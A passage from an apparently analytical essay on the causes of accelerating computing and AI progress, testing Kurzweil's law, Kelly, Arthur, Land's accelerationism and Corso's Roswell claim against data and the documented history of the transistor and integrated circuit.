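| 1965–1975 | 44% |
| 1975–1985 | 24% |
| 1985–1995 | 110% |
| 1995–2006 | 84% |

Growth slowed for three decades in a row, sped up sharply, and then slowed again. If Kurzweil's law held from decade to decade, each decade's rate would be higher than the one before. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s.

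The two series differ most before the Second World War. Doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 amounts to 26% a year, but that period includes the first electronic computers, and in Nordhaus's data most of the improvement came at the end. He estimates that growth most likely sped up in 1944, when vacuum tubes were starting to replace gears and relays, though neighbouring years fit almost as well. Another of his calculations gives growth of about 3% a year before the 1940s, probably close to the rate for the whole economy. He warns that the early figures could contain large errors, but only a very large error would turn 3% into 26%.

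Kurzweil's law therefore mainly describes a long upward trend, and it fits individual decades poorly. The feedback behind it is real, since engineers use computers to design better ones. But they have done so for many decades, so the feedback can't explain why training compute began to grow faster around 2010, or why capability scores began to rise faster in 2024, unless it became stronger at those times.

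### Technology as a self-directing process

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine Wired, looks for the cause in the nature of technology. In *What Technology Wants*, he uses the word "technium" for the sum of all technologies, including the self-reinforcing system by which people create new ones. In *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, an essay on his website, The Technium, he argues that Moore's law must be more than a target that chipmakers set for themselves, because other technologies improved exponentially when people hadn't noticed a trend to work towards. Magnetic storage began to improve exponentially in 1956, almost a decade before Moore's forecast. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves for the falling cost of reading DNA, reviewers replied that they knew of no evidence for an exponential fall.

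Kelly also observed that nearly all the technologies that improve this way benefit from getting smaller. A smaller transistor is faster and cheaper and uses less power, whereas a bigger aircraft needs more energy. He concludes that physics determines how these technologies progress, and that engineers on another planet would discover their own version of Moore's law. He also cited solar panels, which had not improved like chips, however much investors wanted them to. The price of solar panels fell steeply in the following decade, which weakens that example.

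One objection is that companies and governments change the pace of progress, and Kelly himself gives some of the best examples. Until 1990, IBM increased the density of its hard disks by about 25% a year, which was easily enough to protect its profits. Smaller rivals were improving faster, so IBM then told its engineers to reach 60% a year, and by the late 1990s density was more than doubling each year. Larry Roberts, who designed the forerunner of the internet, found that the cost of sending data halved every 79 months before American deregulation in about 1993, and every 12 months once new fibre-optic equipment and competition had arrived. Moore recalled that chipmakers trying to get ahead of each other had moved from a new generation every three years to one every two years.

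Moore said that his law was really about economics. *Fifty Years of Moore's Law 101*, by HughPickens.com, quotes the chip specialist Chris Mack, who says nothing about the law was inevitable and credits hard work, ingenuity and market incentives.

Kelly replies that money and laws affect when an advance comes more than which advance comes next. He guesses that even a world under Soviet rule would have followed the same path, only more slowly. Nobody can test this directly, though many cases of simultaneous discovery give him some support. But Kelly attributes the pace of progress to such things as the size of the economy and the number of engineers, so even if his theory is correct, the speed-ups still have ordinary causes.

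The economist W. Brian Arthur gives a less fatalistic version in *The Nature of Technology* (2009). He argues that new technologies combine existing ones, so every invention adds to the stock of parts for later inventors. Ten parts can form 45 pairs and 20 parts can form 190, so the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of parts. AlexNet is a good example of a new technology that combined existing ones.

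In Arthur's account, technology builds itself out of itself, but only through people, who have to pick promising combinations of existing technologies and pay to try them. As the number of possible combinations grows beyond what anyone can test, progress depends more and more on the number of researchers and their funding.

### Land's claim about capitalism

In his 1993 essay *Machinic Desire*, the British philosopher Nick Land described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". Quotewise reproduces the full sentence, in which this intelligence must assemble itself entirely from its enemy's resources. According to d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, Land has long believed that capitalism is AI.

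The claim that progress drives itself is partly a familiar idea about feedback. Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, contrasts a thermostat, which corrects any drift in temperature, with a process in which commerce and industry keep stimulating each other. He thinks that this kind of process grows for its own sake and that humanity is only its temporary host. Epoch AI's *GATE* model contains a similar loop between AI and economic output. Economists can measure the strength of such a loop without assuming that it has a purpose.

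Land's theory is distinctive in its view of time. *Pensare sull'orlo del collasso*, an Italian article on his philosophy, explains that in his theory the future exists as fully as the past and can interfere with the present. If so, historians might hope to find effects that no earlier cause could have produced, such as a working design that nobody at the time had the knowledge to make. Land's short introduction offers no such case. Companies build data centres because of what they expect AI to become, but that expectation exists in the present and can turn out to be wrong.

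Some of Land's readers have judged his claim by the evidence. A critic in e-flux objected that capitalism was delivering little more than slightly better consumer gadgets. This was a fair test of whether technology was racing ahead, but progress in AI has since made the objection much weaker. Urbanomic's *Editors' Introduction* (2015) describes a more specific vision in Land's writings, a worldwide circuit that reaches infinite density in 2012. The vision failed as a forecast, but it may be unfair to read it as one because those writings mix philosophy with fiction.

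Land later defines capital as whatever consistently feeds acceleration, so such tests can't refute his claim. A government programme that sped up computing more than any company did would count as capital. If progress stalled, he could blame one of the "retardations" he allows for. Fast progress therefore can't support his theory over an economic one, because slow progress would not have counted against it.

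### Corso's claim about Roswell

In *The Day After Roswell* (1997), Philip Corso, a retired American army officer, and his co-author Birnes claim that modern electronics came from an alien craft that crashed near Roswell, New Mexico, in July 1947. The US Air Force later identified the debris as a balloon from a secret project. Corso wrote that in 1961, while working in army research, he found charred silicon wafers in his files, about the size of a coin and etched with fine lines. He claimed that the army had secretly given such pieces to engineers soon after the crash.

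Corso's chapter on the wafers, which a blog reposted as *Roswell leading to the circuit board technology* (2023), depends heavily on hearsay. Corso recounts a talk with an American general that Wernher von Braun described to the rocket pioneer Hermann Oberth, who then told Corso about it. He first says it is pure speculation whether the general took any wreckage to Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company. By the end of the chapter, he states as fact that people there had seen the wreckage in 1947.

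Still, his claim is easier to test than Land's. He cites historians who say that nobody foresaw the transistor before 1947, and he writes that the silicon transistor then seemed to arrive within months. Patents and laboratory notebooks contradict both statements.

A transistor can use a small electrical signal to control a larger one, as a vacuum tube does, but without a heated filament. Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on such a device in October 1926, according to the Computer History Museum's *1926*, and for another in 1928. He probably never made one that worked. In 1938 two German physicists reported that a crystal with three electrodes could amplify very slow signals, and in December 1939 William Shockley of Bell Labs wrote that a semiconductor amplifier was possible in principle.

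The next step was an accident. In February 1940 Russell Ohl, also at Bell Labs, was testing silicon for use in radar when he found that the current through one slab jumped when light hit it. The Computer History Museum's *1940* explains that a seam ran through the slab. Traces of phosphorus on one side gave the silicon a few extra electrons, while boron on the other left it slightly short of them. Engineers call this boundary a p-n junction, and Shockley based his 1948 transistor design on it.

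Shockley designed another kind of amplifier in April 1945, but it failed. The following year John Bardeen suggested that electrons on the surface of the material might be blocking the electric field, and he and Walter Brattain began to study the surface. On 16 December 1947 they used a plastic wedge to hold two gold contacts against a piece of germanium and amplified a signal by up to 100 times, according to the Computer History Museum's *1947*. Their success grew out of a failed experiment and a diagnosis that both came before the crash. Corso concedes that Shockley was working on a transistor in 1946.

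The device was also made of germanium, whereas Corso's story requires silicon. IEEE Spectrum's *The Lost History of the Transistor* describes a conference in May 1954 where one speaker after another complained about how hard it was to make transistors from silicon, until the last speaker announced that he had a few silicon transistors in his pocket.

Corso's wafers were supposedly integrated circuits, which took longer still to develop. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments recorded his first working circuit on 12 September 1958, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Integrated Circuit*. His company's first product connected the components with fine gold wires, which made mass production impractical. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor solved this problem in 1959. He laid metal strips over an insulating layer of oxide, and the patent dispute that followed lasted until 1970, according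 to IEEE Spectrum's *July 1958*.

Bell Labs had developed almost all of the silicon technology that the integrated circuit's two inventors used, as *From Bell Labs to Silicon Valley* (2007) points out, but it did not invent the integrated circuit. If its engineers had examined a finished integrated circuit in 1947, it is hard to see why they would have started with a single germanium component and let two other companies put the parts together 11 years later.

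Nordhaus's figures don't fit the story either. The cost of computing began falling sharply around 1944, about three years before the crash. Computer makers adopted transistors between 1953 and 1956, and computing power per dollar grew slightly more slowly in the decade after 1955 than in the decade before.

### Looking for a hidden source in the last decade

Similar checks would work for any claim of a hidden source, whether aliens or a secret laboratory. If a technology came from such a source, it should appear without forerunners, and its performance should jump at times when spending and research effort had not. Outsiders who follow the published methods should also fail to reproduce the results.

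Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Companies keep trade secrets, and a good idea can bring a large gain cheaply, as training models to reason did in 2024. A hidden source becomes a serious possibility only if the signs occur in the same advance.

The best-known advances in AI since 2012, including AlexNet and the transformer, all have forerunners, and Nvidia can list the sources of its gains in chip speed. Coyle and Hampton also found that the fall in computing costs slowed, even after accounting for cloud computing, whereas a secret supply of superior chip technology should have sped it up.

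Most of the growth in training compute came from spending, which company accounts record. The source of software gains is less certain. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the gain from better methods up to 2023 is 6.5 times what Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct from known inventions. That gap leaves room for a hidden source but is weak evidence for one, because both estimates are uncertain by far more than a factor of 6.5, and better training data could also explain the difference.

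Outsiders have also reproduced much of the progress. Patel and Han recovered a 15-fold efficiency gain from public recipes and datasets, and DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 only four months later.

The most recent period is the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. METR's staff saw the unredacted evidence and attributed the speed-up to AI tools and other ordinary causes. Openly available models also stay close behind the best closed ones, so anyone who suspects a hidden source has to explain how developers without access to it keep up.
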